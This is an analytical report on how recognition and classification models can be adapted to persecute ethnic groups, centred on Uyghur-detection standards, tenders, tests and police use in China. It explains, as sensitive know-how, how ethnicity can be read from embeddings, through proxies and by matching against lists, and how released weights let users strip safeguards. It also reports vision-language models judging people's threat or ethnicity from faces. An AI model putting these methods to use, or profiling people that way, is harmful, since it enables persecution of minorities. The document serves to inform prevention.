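# Preventing recognition and classification models from being used to persecute groups

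## What it means to turn a recognition model against a group

Recognition and classification models are computer programs that learn from examples to match or sort faces, photographs, languages, DNA samples and other things. Most do routine jobs, like unlocking a phone or checking a traveller against a passport photo, but some police forces have used them to pick out members of an ethnic group. In January 2018 Huawei, China's largest technology company, recorded the results of a joint test with the Chinese face recognition firm Megvii. Megvii's software passed a check named "Uyghur alert", which meant the system could alert the police when it detected the face of a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority. The surveillance research group IPVM made the document public in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), and Huawei replied that this was simply a test with no real-world use.

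That product could both match a face to a person and assign a face to a category, two abilities that people often confuse.

### Matching a person and sorting people

A recognition model is used to determine whether two samples come from the same person. Face recognition has three steps, which the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls detection, feature extraction and comparison. The detector finds a face in an image, then crops and resizes it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. The feature extractor, now a neural network, turns those pixels into a list of numbers. The comparator takes two such lists and returns a similarity score, and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a match. The process is called verification when a new photo is compared with one known face, and identification when it is used to search a whole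 database. With posed, well-lit photographs, the leading 2023 algorithms returned the right entry 99.9% of the time when searching 12 million mugshots. Accuracy falls sharply when the subject does not cooperate.

An attribute classifier, by contrast, takes one sample and returns a category such as an age band, a sex or a supposed ethnic group. It needs no database of known people and does not identify the person. When the category is ethnic, the usual term is ethnicity detection. The US Congressional Research Service, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), noted that vendors sometimes market such classifiers as facial recognition, and that there is no agreed definition of that term. One bill before the 119th US Congress, H.R. 3782, would define facial recognition as a system that identifies and verifies an individual. Read literally, that wording would miss a camera that flags every passer-by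 of one ethnicity without identifying anyone.

### Embeddings and templates

The feature extractor outputs a list of numbers called an embedding. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) is still about the clearest account of how embeddings work. Its network, built at Google, turned each face into 128 numbers, scaled so that every face is a point on a sphere of radius one. The closer two points are, the more alike the faces. The paper measures squared distance, which runs from 0.0 for identical faces to 4.0 for points on opposite sides of the sphere. In the photographs it uses as an illustration, a cut-off of 1.1 correctly sorted every pair into "same person" or "different people".

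A toy version with two numbers in place of 128 shows the arithmetic.

| Photograph | Embedding | Squared distance from the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman A, outdoors | (0.80, 0.60) | 0 |
| Woman A, indoors, a year later | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.08 |
| Woman B | (−0.60, 0.80) | 2.00 |

The distance in the second row is (0.80 − 0.60)² + (0.60 − 0.80)² = 0.08, far below the threshold of 1.1, so the system reports a match. Woman B's distance of 2.00 is above the threshold, so the system treats her as a stranger.

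The network learns to place faces this way from triplets of photographs: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Training pushes the network *f* towards satisfying

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

for as many triplets as possible, so that a person's own photographs end up closer together than any stranger's, with a margin of 0.2 to spare. Schroff and colleagues used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. The only label the method needs is which pictures show the same person. Nobody has to tell the network about ethnicity, yet embeddings trained for identity turn out to carry it anyway, along with age and gender, as Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, point out.

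A template is the embedding that a system stores for each enrolled person to compare with new photographs. The National Academies treat "template" and "embedding" as synonyms, but the narrower sense is more useful because a thief can steal stored templates, or one agency can give them to another, long after the photographs are gone.

### Fine-tuning, and who holds the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest FaceNet network had 140 million weights, and the smallest, designed for mobile phones, had 4.3 million. Whatever its size, the model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original.

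Fine-tuning means continuing a pretrained model's training on new examples. Suppose somebody wants a classifier for one ethnic group. If they start with an untrained network, they need an enormous number of pictures to teach it what a face is and which differences between faces are only lighting, pose or expression. A network that already handles faces only has to learn to distinguish the group, and a much smaller set of labelled photographs may be enough for that. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that large pretrained models reduce the labelled data and expertise needed for any new task, harmful ones as much as good ones. One of its examples is an oppressive government that adapts a pretrained language model to identify dissidents.

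Whether a stranger can do this depends on where the file is. Released weights are weights that anyone can download. A hosted model stays on its owner's servers, and users send it inputs and get outputs back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set out what the owner gives up by releasing. The owner of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, cut people off, and patch or withdraw the model. OpenAI did the last of these in 2025, when it rolled back an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o that outside testers had found excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it released and which had over 3 million downloads a month. Filters bolted on around a released model are no substitute, since the user can simply delete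 them. (Release has real benefits too, above all independent research that the owner does not control, and Casper and colleagues are not arguing against it.)

Some models fall between public release and hosting. A company can give the weights only to people who sign an agreement, as Meta did with its language model Llama, whose weights then leaked onto a file-sharing network. A vendor can also install a recognition system on a police force's own machines. The system isn't public, but the vendor may not be able to see what the police do with it.

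### Persecution, biased error and uneven policing

Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, defines persecution as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights contrary to international law" because of a group's identity. The grounds it covers are political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender grounds, plus any others that international law universally recognises as impermissible (International Criminal Court, 2021). The deprivation must be connected to another crime in the Court's jurisdiction or to another act on Article 7's list, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment. It must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack must follow from the policy of a state or an organisation, and the perpetrator must know of the attack.

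By that standard, an alarm in a test laboratory is not persecution, but a model can supply the step in which officials decide whom to watch, stop or lock up. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) describes a similar case, a campaign against an ethnic and religious group that includes mass electronic surveillance of every aspect of its members' daily lives. Three of the draft's positions matter for recognition models. Surveillance can count even if domestic law allows it, or if the software is working as designed and with the owner's permission. A single operation also need not be widespread if it is part of a widespread attack. The Office issued its final policy on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law.

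Most public argument about face recognition concerns a different harm, biased error. In *FRTE Demographics*, the US standards agency NIST tracks how often algorithms wrongly match two different people and how often they fail to match two photographs of the same person, broken down by age, sex and race or region of birth. Failures to match often come from poor photography, such as under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people. Wrong matches can lead to people losing a job or their liberty. They occur even with good pictures, and one cause is a training set with too few faces from some group. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that, overall, 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth produce a match. At that rate, comparing one face with a million others of similar age, sex and origin would produce about thirty wrong matches, and more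 for anyone whose group has a higher rate than the average.

Engineers can reduce biased error by improving the model, but an ethnicity detector does harm when it works. A perfectly accurate detector would have equal error rates for every group, and it would serve a persecutor better than an inaccurate one. We therefore learn little about this danger from a fairness audit. The usual fix for biased error, adding training photographs of the people the model gets wrong, might even make those people easier to find.

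Uneven policing is harder to separate from persecution. A police force can use an accurate, unbiased matcher far more heavily in one community than in others. In US law, someone who claims racially selective enforcement must show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, and the Congressional Research Service warned in *Facial Recognition Technology and Law Enforcement* (2020) that this test does not translate easily to automated systems. Such policing can be unlawful and do lasting damage without amounting to persecution, because the deprivation of rights is less severe or because no wider attack on the population is under way. The difference lies almost entirely in how the authorities use the results, and the same cameras and code could be used for both.

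### Who does the turning

The maker of a model can turn it against a group. A company that sells face recognition controls the training data, the weights and the list of functions, so it can add an ethnic category by labeling some faces and training one more output. Safeguards inside the model are close to useless here, since the maker can leave them out. That leaves pressure on the company from laws, sanctions, customers, suppliers and its own staff.

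A customer or agency can put a tool that somebody else made to a new use, often without changing the model. If a police force loads one community's identity photographs into the database that its cameras search, an ordinary matching model becomes a way to track that community. This makes responsibility harder to assign. Responding to the alarm story, Huawei's French branch said that the company makes general-purpose technology and is not involved in the application layer that determines how it is used. That account leaves the blame with whoever built or bought that layer.

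Someone the maker has never met can also download a model's released weights and adapt them to target a group. The clearest precedents involve generative models. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of openly released image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Henderson and colleagues describe someone who fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on mostly toxic posts from the forum 4chan and had it post there. Adapted recognition models are probably harder to notice, since someone can run an ethnicity detector on a private server without publishing its output.

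These roles can overlap. A state laboratory that downloads an open face model is a stranger to the maker, but it may have the data and computing power of a large company, and a safeguard that stops a lone hobbyist may only delay it.

### Where a safeguard can act

Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards by the stage of a model's life when they apply, from choosing training data to monitoring copies already in circulation. Henderson and colleagues review legal and contractual safeguards. Applied together to face data, these safeguards give roughly the following points of intervention.

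| Point | What someone can do there | Where it tends to give way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Leave out of training the material that teaches an unwanted ability; remove ethnic information from stored templates | Another party can supply what is missing |
| Training | Train the model to resist adaptation to a forbidden task, or to lose an ability it has | Enough further training |
| Release | Host the model, share it by agreement, release it in stages, or publish it | Leaks, and rival models that are open |
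| Access | Vet customers, monitor use, enforce terms, cut off offenders | The owner must still be running the service |
| Tracing | Mark a model so that its maker can recognise copies | It works only after a copy is in use |
| Law | Licences, export controls, sanctions, prosecution | Somebody must be able and willing to enforce it |

Safeguards built in through a model's data and training travel with the file, which makes them useful once the model is public. Casper and colleagues say that a user with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning laborious. Henderson and colleagues similarly aim to make a model so hard to adapt to the harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. That may be enough to stop a hobbyist, but a well-funded police ministry might well train its own model.

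Controls on release and access have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what other model makers do. If one company keeps its model behind a service and another publishes an equally capable one, anyone the first company turns away can download the published model. Henderson and colleagues conclude that access control works only if all makers able to train comparable models agree on how to release them.

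## How a recognition model comes to pick out members of a group

There are four main ways to use a recognition model to pick out members of a group. A small second model can predict ethnicity from the embeddings that a face matcher already produces. A general-purpose AI model that takes both pictures and text can sort faces by group when a user asks it to, or after some fine-tuning. An ordinary matcher can search for the people on a list, if everyone on the list belongs to the group. A system can also classify something that tends to go with ethnicity, such as a dialect, a style of dress or a place of worship, instead of ethnicity itself. A safeguard against one of these methods may not prevent the others.

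### Reading ethnicity from an embedding

People from one ethnic group often share features that a face matcher uses to tell individuals apart, so the matcher tends to place their embeddings in the same region of the embedding space. A second model can then pick out members of the group from the embeddings, without the photographs, by learning the boundary between regions. The simplest version multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight, adds up the results and classifies the person as a member if the sum passes a threshold.

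Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, measured how many personal attributes can be predicted from face-recognition embeddings. They ran two public photo collections through two widely used matchers, FaceNet and ArcFace, and kept only the embeddings. They then trained one small network to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings, from gender and hair colour to whether the person wore a necktie, and tested it on people who were absent from the training photographs. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on people who have an attribute and people who lack it, so random guessing scores 50% however rare the attribute is. An attribute counted as easily predictable if it scored above 90%, and as predictable if it did so only on the half of the cases where the network was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable,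 another 35 were predictable, and 39 were neither.

The racial labels came out very differently for the two matchers.

| Label | Balanced accuracy from FaceNet embeddings | Balanced accuracy from ArcFace embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| Asian | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| Indian | 85.2% | 50.2% |

A classifier's poor results on ethnicity don't show that ArcFace templates hide it well, and Terhörst and colleagues warn against that kind of inference. When a classifier fails, the information may be missing, the pattern may be too complex for that classifier, or there may be too few examples to learn it from. Here the third explanation looks likely. Only the smaller collection, with about 13,000 photographs, had racial labels, and the researchers had discarded roughly half of its labels as unreliable. On the larger collection, with over 200,000 photographs,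 the two matchers scored within a few points of each other on most attributes. Öztürk and colleagues also use ArcFace templates in their attempt to remove ethnicity.

The FaceNet scores are also less reliable than they look, because the labels in the smaller collection came from an earlier classifier's scores. Terhörst and colleagues turned those scores into labels using thresholds that they checked by hand on small samples. A score of 97.4% therefore partly measures agreement between two programs. Still, a small network got most of these labels right from 128 numbers per face.

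### Asking a general model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Its vision encoder turns the picture into an embedding, much as a face matcher does, but is trained on all kinds of pictures. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested 41 publicly available models of this general kind. They put simple classifiers on top of the embeddings to sort faces into four groups: "Caucasian Latin", East Asian, African American and Asian Indian. The best combination of model and classifier was right 95.84% of the time.

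The 95.84% accuracy makes the classifier look better than it is, because 76% of the people belonged to the largest group. Some versions of the Segment Anything Model, which Meta built to outline objects in pictures, scored exactly 76.00%, the same as a program that assigned every face to the largest group. The smallest group made up 4.8% of the dataset. If the sample of 500 people kept that proportion, it included 24 people from that group and 240 photographs of them. An accuracy of 95.84% on 5,000 photographs leaves 208 mistakes, so in principle a classifier could reach it while getting most of the smallest group wrong. Sony and colleagues report only average accuracy, so readers can't tell how the mistakes were spread across groups.

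A user can also ask a vision-language model to identify a person's race or ethnicity, without using a dedicated classifier. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested this in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* on nearly 2,000 photographs from FairFace, a public set of faces that researchers use to test for racial bias. They used the same number of faces from each of seven groups, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The best model, InternVL2.5, was right 69.32% of the time, two others just over 68%, and the worst just over 23%. Two of the models labelled between 73% and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, and another did not identify any Latino or Southeast Asian faces correctly in tightly cropped pictures.

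These are small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the largest commercial systems may score higher, and fine-tuning can raise the scores of small models too. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, fine-tuned Google's vision-language model PaliGemma on FairFace's 86,744 labelled training photographs and reached 81.1% on race. Their test set was larger and less evenly balanced than that of Atabuzzaman and Thomas, so the two results are only roughly comparable. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o photographs of several people along with a description of a person, and the model could pick out someone by a combination of facial and physical attributes, including race, haircut, clothing colour and posture. This would be more useful to a police officer searching camera footage than an ethnic label alone, and the first application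 the paper lists is "enhanced surveillance".

The owner of a hosted model can train it to refuse to label a person's ethnicity, but general models often answer questions that a photograph can't settle. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested each model on more than 100,000 pairs of faces and questions. Models routinely judged from a face whether somebody was qualified, ill or a threat, or what job they did. The weakest model did so on 99% of the questions where it should have said that the picture gave no answer. These questions were about status and danger rather than ethnicity, but a model that rates strangers as threatening from a portrait is unlikely to reliably refuse a request for an ethnic label.

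### How much a detector costs

Adding an ethnicity detector to a face matcher is harder than the studies of embeddings suggest, according to Conor Healy, who has studied the commercial products closely. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021) is the expert evidence he gave, as government director of IPVM, to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. He said that vendors market ethnicity detection as an extension of face recognition, but that it is a distinct technology that takes "a separate process and a significant investment" to build. In his view, a developer would need hand-picked sets of thousands of Uyghur faces, which would probably take thousands of hours of work to make.

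If detectors are expensive to build, only companies and governments can have them, and a company that has one can hardly claim it built it by accident. If they are cheap, a small group with a downloaded model may be able to make one, and any safeguard that works by raising the cost would have to raise it a lot.

The experiments suggest that the technical work is small. In each round of their test, Sony and colleagues trained on 4,000 photographs of 400 people, perhaps 19 of them from the smallest group. Terhörst and colleagues had at most about 9,000 training photographs with racial labels. Both teams built on a model that someone else had already trained, so the most demanding part of the work was already done.

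But these experiments used broad categories such as White, Black and Asian, many of the photographs showed celebrities, and none of the experiments tried to separate Uyghurs from their neighbours. The confusion between Southeast Asian and East Asian faces in Atabuzzaman and Thomas's work suggests that accuracy drops quickly when groups resemble one another. Street cameras also produce worse pictures than those in these collections. The product Healy had in mind must cope with both problems, which makes his case for a large set of labelled faces stronger.

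Healy's estimate is a judgement about what a developer would need, not a measurement. The most concrete evidence of labour in his report is that the Chinese camera maker Hikvision advertised jobs in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, for people to label images and video, and accepted only Han Chinese applicants. Healy says it is unclear what projects the work was for.

I would put it this way if forced to choose: the detector is a separate decision but not necessarily a large job.

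Matching does not itself assign ethnic categories, so somebody has to choose one and supply examples of it. This is the strongest part of Healy's claim. A government that records ethnicity alongside identity photographs already has its labels, but an outsider would have to find and label the faces, which for a small minority could take longer than the rest of the work.

### Matching against a list

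The simplest way to pick out members of an ethnic group doesn't require a model that labels ethnicity. An agency loads one community's identity photographs into an ordinary face recognition system, which matches faces against them as it would against photographs of fugitives. The only information about ethnicity is in the agency's choice of whose photographs to load.

It is hard to change a recognition model so that it cannot pick out members of a group by matching people against a list. Inspecting the weights would reveal only a normal matcher, and removing ethnic information from the embeddings would not help, because the system does not need it. Any change that stopped the model from matching people against a list of Uyghurs would also stop it from matching them against a list of employees at an office door.

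Checking 100,000 passing faces against a list of 10,000 members of a group takes a billion comparisons. At the false match rate that NIST sets in its tests on people of similar age, sex and origin, that would give 30,000 wrong matches. The true number should be much lower, because a real crowd is more mixed and a careful operator would set a stricter threshold. Strangers who look less like the people on the list will match less often, so the wrong matches probably fall mostly on other members of the same group, and a list of some members would then work as a crude detector for the rest.

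General models can also match faces, though their published scores are so far poor compared with those of dedicated systems. The best encoder that Sony and colleagues tested recognised 96.77% of the pairs that showed the same person in a standard set of news and web photographs, without fine-tuning, at a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of the pairs that showed different people. The best score fell to about 21% when the two photographs were taken decades apart. A false match rate of 1% is also far too high for searching a list, since each passer-by would match about 100 people on a list of 10,000 strangers.

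*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares how evenly the matching errors of multimodal LLMs are spread across ethnic groups. One of its results shows that a model can score well on fairness because it can hardly tell any two people apart. On one test, Ovis1.5 had the most even error rates of all the models, but its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where wrong matches and missed matches are equally common) was 49.18%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

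### Proxies

A proxy is something that tends to accompany group membership and is easier for a system to detect. Location is the simplest example. Healy describes a contract that required face recognition cameras at the entrances of all 967 mosques in Moyu County, Xinjiang. These cameras don't need to classify faces by group, because entering a mosque already suggests membership. If they can also match faces to identities, they can produce a list of worshippers, and an ordinary face matcher can then look for those people anywhere else.

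A model can also pick out members of a group by their appearance. Terhörst and colleagues found that beards and hats were among the easiest features to predict from a FaceNet embedding, with over 90% balanced accuracy. This surprised them because face recognition is supposed to ignore features that people can easily change. Dahua, another Chinese camera maker, offered beard analysis in the same software kit as a Uyghur label, according to Healy.

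A classifier can also come to rely on proxies without anyone planning it. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas used a looser crop that left more of the background in the picture, the weakest model, MMaDA-MixCoT, gained about 14 percentage points on race overall and about 24 on East Asian faces. They attributed this to heavy reliance on background cues. Such a score partly measures how well a model guesses from the surroundings as well as how well it reads faces, and the guessing may not work on a street camera that films everyone against the same background.

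Skin colour is a poor proxy for race, though it may seem an obvious one. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) measured skin colour across the photographs in the dataset it introduced and found that it could not distinguish East Asian from White faces. The measurement also varies with lighting, and over time for the same person.

Names and speech can also indicate group membership. A program that guesses a caller's dialect to route a phone call produces a label that may closely track ethnicity or region of origin, and so does a program that sorts surnames. A rule against ethnicity classifiers might not cover either program, because neither explicitly labels people by ethnicity. Anyone using the dialect program can say that it only classifies dialects.

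### Fairness data and the path into surveillance

Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace because public face datasets were mostly White, so models trained on them did worse on everyone else. They collected 108,501 faces, mainly from the photo site Flickr, and balanced them across seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They argued that leaving out major groups such as Middle Eastern people was itself "a strong form of discrimination". Three paid online workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and a label stood if at least two agreed. The labels therefore record what strangers thought each person looked like, and a high score on FairFace means agreement with their judgments.

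Auditors have used FairFace as intended. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) tested its faces for bias in how vision-language models connect health professions with race and gender. The audit used FairFace because it was balanced and distinguished groups that other datasets had merged.

Those properties are also useful in training data for a race classifier. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained one themselves to show that their data gave more even results, and AlDahoul and colleagues used the same labels for their fine-tuned model. By 2019, according to Kärkkäinen and Joo, most commercial services had stopped offering race classification after embarrassing incidents such as Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas. Anyone could use the public labels to rebuild what those companies had dropped. A score from a bias audit can also measure how well a model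 would sort people, as Atabuzzaman and Thomas's figures for Southeast Asian faces do.

FairFace probably doesn't help a persecuting state much, because it has no category for Uyghurs or for most other minorities a government might want to single out, and a state can make its own labels. It helps a small group with few resources more, provided that one of its seven broad categories is good enough for what they want. But withdrawing the data would leave auditors without a common way to find out which people a system fails, and those people often belong to the same minorities. The case for keeping such datasets seems stronger the more the worry is about states.

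Computer vision research has contributed to surveillance through much more than one dataset. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from a leading computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to Nature Asia's *Research press release* (2025), the number of papers that fed into surveillance-related patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, with the United States and China far ahead of other countries. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The researchers also noted that papers often call people "objects", which makes the possible use harder to see.

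A citation in a patent is weak evidence about any particular harm, because companies patent things they never build, and software that finds people in pictures can also stop a car from hitting them. On the other hand, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its own study of surveillance research that the published literature leaves out classified work and whatever companies keep to themselves. The Kalluri study does support the claim that finding and analysing people is a main line of work in the field, so somebody who wants to turn a model against a group can start from a large body of public research.

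### When most alarms are wrong

Ethnicity detectors make many mistakes, and most of the people they flag can be non-members when the group is a small share of those scanned. Suppose a camera network scans 1,000,000 passers-by, 1% of whom belong to the group, and the detector flags 90% of members and 5% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 members and 49,500 of the 990,000 others, so only about 15% of the 58,500 people flagged are members.

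This detector has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, which is enough for the "easily predictable" grade on the measure that Terhörst and colleagues used. Most of its alarms are wrong because the group is rare, and a much larger share of them would be right in a place where more of the passers-by are members.

| Members among 1,000,000 passers-by | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
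| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Even in the first row, the detector flags nine out of ten members of the group, and a member is 18 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else. The police have 58,500 people to look at instead of a million, and an identity check or a face match can correct many of the mistakes. The 49,500 people flagged by mistake may be stopped, searched or named in a file, and they are likely to include many people from other minorities who look similar.

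Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the unreliability of vision-language models is itself a reason to worry about their use in video surveillance. An operator who sees an alert does not see how weak the evidence behind it is, or may not care. Healy reports that Kingsoft, a Chinese cloud company, published a guide to its face analysis service in which a sample face was classified as Uyghur with 48.7% confidence.

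False alarms hurt most businesses. A shop that keeps accusing honest customers of theft will lose them, so it has a reason to make its system stricter. A police force that answers to nobody for wrongful stops has no such reason and may prefer a looser setting. Suppose it lowers the threshold until the detector flags 99% of members and 20% of everyone else. In the crowd of a million, that gives 9,900 correct alarms and 198,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the alarms are correct. The detector is now worse by the usual measures, but it finds 900 more members of the group.

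## Ethnicity detection in Chinese policing

China's Ministry of Public Security was prepared to accept an ethnicity detector that raised many false alarms. Its 2017 draft standard for face recognition in surveillance systems listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the facial attributes. IPVM, which found the draft, reported that the required accuracy was only 70%. If 1,000 of every million people who walk past a city's cameras are Uyghurs, and the detector correctly classifies 70% of Uyghurs and 70% of everyone else, it flags 700 Uyghurs and 299,700 other people per million. About one alarm in 430 is then correct.

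The records that followed vary in strength as evidence. Standards and tenders show what officials wanted, patents show what companies thought worth protecting, and software manuals show what companies offered customers. Test reports are stronger evidence because someone had to run the software. Confirmation that police used a detector on people in the street is much rarer, and the most specific figure comes from a single newspaper investigation.

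### What officials asked for

The ministry never published the draft, possibly because IPVM had exposed it. But a national police standard from the same year, GA/T 1400.3-2017, lists "ethnicity" and "skin color" among the attributes a system should detect, without naming any group. Healy found the same or similar requirements in other standards from 2017 and 2020. One of them includes a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a person is to belong to a particular, unnamed ethnic group. (Healy describes it as a standard for Xinjiang, but its prefix, DB4403, normally belongs to the city of Shenzhen.) Officially these features are only "recommended", though one supplier of the standards advises readers to treat that word as "mandatory".

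Healy takes "ethnicity" in these texts to mean Uyghur. The 2017 draft supports this inference, but the same field could hold Tibetan or any other label.

Charles Rollet, who wrote IPVM's study of the standards, said in Context's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that the standards were shaping networks from Beijing housing developments to police systems in Hubei province. IPVM named Dahua and Hikvision as co-authors. Dahua said it was false that it had helped draft standards for detecting ethnic groups, and that it had no part in the database section that mentions those groups. Hikvision replied that it was committed to the highest standards. Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* dismissed both replies as carefully worded non-denials, which seems fair for Hikvision's but a little harsh on Dahua's, which did deny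 something specific.

Tenders are firmer evidence because each comes from a buyer with money to spend. IPVM listed twelve that required Uyghur recognition between January 2018 and October 2019, in eleven provincial-level areas, none of them Xinjiang. The provincial police in Gansu wanted software that would label captured faces by age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)", Han being China's majority group. Another buyer was a court in Yulin, in the southern region of Guangxi. The requirement also appeared in a project to modernise old housing estates in Suqian, in Jiangsu province, and in a security system for an armed police unit in Qingdao.

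The Suqian wording lists age, ethnicity, gender, glasses "or Uyghurs", which reads as if somebody had pasted in a vendor's feature list. Some of these buyers may have asked for a function they had no particular plan to use. A tender also doesn't show whether the winning bidder delivered a working detector, and IPVM could not tell from the files who was supplying the software. Still, a dozen local buyers in different parts of the country are unlikely to have chosen the same unusual requirement by chance. IPVM concluded that the central government was planning it, and the draft standard makes that likely.

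### The Huawei and Megvii test

In the joint test that Huawei recorded on 8 January 2018, Huawei provided the servers, storage, network equipment, cloud platform and cameras, and Megvii provided the face recognition software. IPVM found that "Uyghur alert" was one of dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's software that Huawei had verified on this equipment. The software also passed a separate check for determining "ethnicity" as part of its facial attribute analysis. IPVM's president, John Honovich, told CNBC, in an interview that The Standard carried, that Megvii's software would generate the alarm and send it to Huawei's system, where police or other monitors could review it and respond.

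An interoperability test checks whether two companies' products work together, so a pass means that the alarm ran on Huawei's platform but is probably weak evidence of its accuracy. Honovich doubted that any software could recognise ethnicity accurately, especially from street cameras with bad angles and poor light. The report recorded no customer installations of the combination. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition product, with a note that the two companies had completed a joint test, but IPVM could not establish that it was this one.

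Neither Huawei nor Megvii disputed that the document was genuine. Huawei said the test had not been applied in the real world and that it supplied only general-purpose products for such testing, with no custom algorithms. A week later it said that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, does not condone the use of its technology to discriminate, and was investigating. Megvii said its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and that its business was about the safety and well-being of individuals. It would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander" and said the legal use of face recognition in public places did not target any ethnic group.

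Huawei's account fits the division of labour in the test, since its part was general equipment. However, Healy found that in July 2018 Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied for a patent on a system that classifies passers-by as Han or Uyghur. The application casts doubt on Huawei's claim that it does not develop such systems, though it does not show that a product was built. Megvii's reply is harder to accept because the function with "Uyghur" in its name was part of Megvii's software, even though most of the product may well have had nothing to do with ethnicity.

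### Half a million checks in a month

The strongest evidence of actual use came in April 2019, when the New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River, had run a system that checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a month, or about once every five seconds. According to The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019), the newspaper also found police using the technology in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and across the coastal province of Fujian. The systems recorded the comings and goings of people they classified as Uyghurs so that officers could search the records later. Demand was growing, with almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions involved.

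Hong Kong Free Press (2019), citing the same investigation, reported that authorities in Shaanxi province had wanted a camera system that could distinguish "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes", and that experts told the Times they knew of no earlier case of a government intentionally using AI for racial profiling. The Ministry of Public Security did not answer the newspaper's fax.

The Sanmenxia figure counts checks, so somebody who walked past ten cameras may have been counted ten times. It does not show how many people the software flagged, how many of those were Uyghurs, or what officers then did. If few Uyghurs lived there, most alarms were probably false. As evidence that police ran a detector on the general public, though, the figure is much better than a tender. It is also consistent with the 2017 standards on Healy's list, one of which has the prefix for Henan, the province where Sanmenxia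 is located.

### Hikvision, Dahua and Alibaba

Many Chinese companies named Uyghurs in their technical documents in these years. The table draws on the documents Healy collected. The manuals are stronger evidence than the patents, since a programmer's manual normally describes code that exists.

| Company | Document | Categories for a face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Patent application, July 2018 | Han, Uyghur |
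| Megvii | Patent application, June 2019 | Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, unknown |
| SenseTime | Patent application, July 2019 | Han, non-Han and unknown, or the same five as Megvii |
| Hikvision | Camera description, 2019 | Ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han" |
| Dahua | Software development kit, exposed in 2020 | Uyghur, non-Uyghur |
| Tiandy | Software development kit, July 2020 | Yellow, black, white, "the Uyghurs" |
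| Alibaba Cloud | Programmer's guide, exposed in 2020 | Uyghur or not |

Dahua's kit and the ministry's 2017 draft both listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" under face attribute recognition. The simplest explanation is that Dahua's engineers built the kit to match the ministry's list.

In November 2019, IPVM reported that Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a camera that could analyse sex, ethnicity, skin colour, glasses, masks, caps and beards with an accuracy of "no less than 90%". Hikvision had published no test to support that figure. The page had been online since April 2019, the same month the New York Times reported that Hikvision had begun phasing out the ethnicity feature in 2018. Hikvision deleted the page soon after IPVM asked about it and declined to comment.

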